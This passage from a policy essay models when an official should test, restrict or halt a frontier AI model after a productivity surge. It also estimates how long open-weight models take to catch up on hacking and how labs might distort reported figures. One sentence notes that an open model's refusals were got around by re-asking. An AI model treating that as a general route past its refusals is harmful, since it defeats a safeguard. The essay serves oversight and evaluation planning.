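More testing has to be valued differently, because a test prevents damage only if someone acts on the result. Suppose it costs $300 million, mostly by delaying the release. It flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the official recommends restricted access only if it flags this one. The expected gain, in billions of dollars, is

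$$0.8p\,(5-1.5) - 0.1(1-p)(1.5) - 0.3 = 2.95p - 0.45$$

This is positive when $p$ is above about 15%.

| Response | Break-even probability | Gain with no surge (10%) | Gain with no information (20%) | Gain after a surge (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then restrict access if the test flags the model | 15% | −$0.16 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Restrict access at once | 30% | −$1.00 billion | −$0.50 billion | $0.35 billion |
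| Halt at once | 56% | −$4.10 billion | −$3.20 billion | −$1.67 billion |

The surge makes testing clearly worthwhile, but the model is still more likely than not to be harmless, so a halt would lose money on average. Restricting access immediately would save money on average, but testing first is worth nearly twice as much because it usually avoids restricting a safe model. If the test flags the model, the probability of danger rises to about 82%, and restricting access is easy to justify.

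If a surge were the only evidence for a halt, its noise-to-signal ratio would have to be 0.2 for the halt to break even. That is almost as good as the best of the currency-crisis indicators, which economists could test on dozens of past crises.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. Karnofsky thinks a biological weapon could plausibly cause trillions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $1 trillion and the other figures stayed the same, a halt would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.6%. The official would then favour a halt even without a surge, when she puts the probability at 10%, so the productivity signal would not change her decision.

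The break-even probability also depends on rivals. If another laboratory is about to release a similar model, halting this one might prevent only 20% of the damage. The break-even probability would then be 250%, so even a perfectly reliable alarm could not justify a halt unless the rivals stopped too.

The developer would weigh the decision differently from the official, because most of the damage would fall on other people. If it bore the full cost of restricting access but only a tenth of the damage from an attack, it would spend $1.5 billion to save at most $0.5 billion. This is a reason for governments to settle the response before an alarm rather than leave it to the developer afterward.

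### The months before open models catch up

A signal that comes after a dangerous capability can still give defenders time to prepare before an open-weight model has it, because such capabilities usually spread in stages. At first only a laboratory's staff can use the capability, then its customers, who are subject to monitoring and safeguards. Later, someone releases an open-weight model with the same capability, and nobody can withdraw it.

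AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this gap at 4 to 7 months for hacking, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI tested, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

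The official's share of this time depends on when she hears about the capability.

| When she learns of it | Time left before an open model matches it |
|---|---|
| Six weeks before release, while only staff are using it | 5.4 to 8.4 months |
| On release | 4 to 7 months |
| Two months after release | 2 to 5 months |
| Five months after release | −1 to 2 months |

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the public heard of it, so prompt reports on internal models could have given her the time in the top row. METR's November assessment came about two months too late to predict Astra's hacking skill, but early enough to help somewhat in preparing for an open model with the same skill.

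Some preparations fit into this window. A hospital can install security updates in a few weeks, and a software company can search its own code for flaws. But Clymer and colleagues say that most of the safety practices they recommend, such as protecting a model from determined thieves, need more than two years of preparation. The official would have to start those well before any alarm.

The window could also be shorter than AISI's estimate, and it would end immediately if someone stole a closed model's weights. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did little to get the best performance out of them. But it warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The estimate applies only to hacking, so the official can't use it to plan for persuasion.

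Once an open model catches up, attackers may pay less than they would have for the closed one. A full attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. It also sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

### What happens when companies know the figures matter

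Companies already have reasons to overstate productivity figures to impress investors and recruits, or to understate them to attract less attention from regulators. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, companies will probably share good results voluntarily and report weak ones selectively or not at all. Individual researchers can distort the figures too. To protect their reputations, they might play down AI's part in an important decision. They might also stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

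These problems get worse if a high figure triggers a burdensome response. Suppose a law required a laboratory to halt once AI led half of its research tasks. The laboratory could have a person click "approve" at every step, so that AI no longer led the tasks on paper. The official would see the figure fall, even though research was going almost as fast as before and the risk was rising.

A government official could detect distorted reporting by comparing measures that are hard to distort together. If the reported share of research led by AI fell while the laboratory used increasing computing power to run AI for its own staff, the official would have reason to look closer. Records of how researchers spend their time would show whether each approval took two seconds or an hour.

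A milder response also gives laboratories less reason to cheat. In the invented example, a halt costs $5 billion and extra testing costs $300 million, so a laboratory would gain about 17 times as much by hiding a surge if the response were a halt rather than extra testing. Using the productivity signal only to decide when to test therefore helps keep it accurate.

Fines do little to deter misleading reports. New York prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company facing a delay that would cost $300 million could treat the fine as a minor expense. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and they would probably redact details of what makes their research faster.

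Secret internal models are harder to deal with because the official may not know they exist. According to Clymer and colleagues, government institutes in 2025 tested models only before release and had no way to track those that companies used internally. California's summaries now fill part of this gap, but the companies write them.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which one model makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it about ten times as fast. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. Illinois's law addresses part of this problem by protecting employees who report safety concerns and requiring confidential reporting channels.

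Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular government interviews with staff, and auditors who work inside the companies like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. METR tried something similar during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it was there by invitation, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. A government inspector with a legal right to the data could report a surge to the official in days, without the company having to publish its research secrets.
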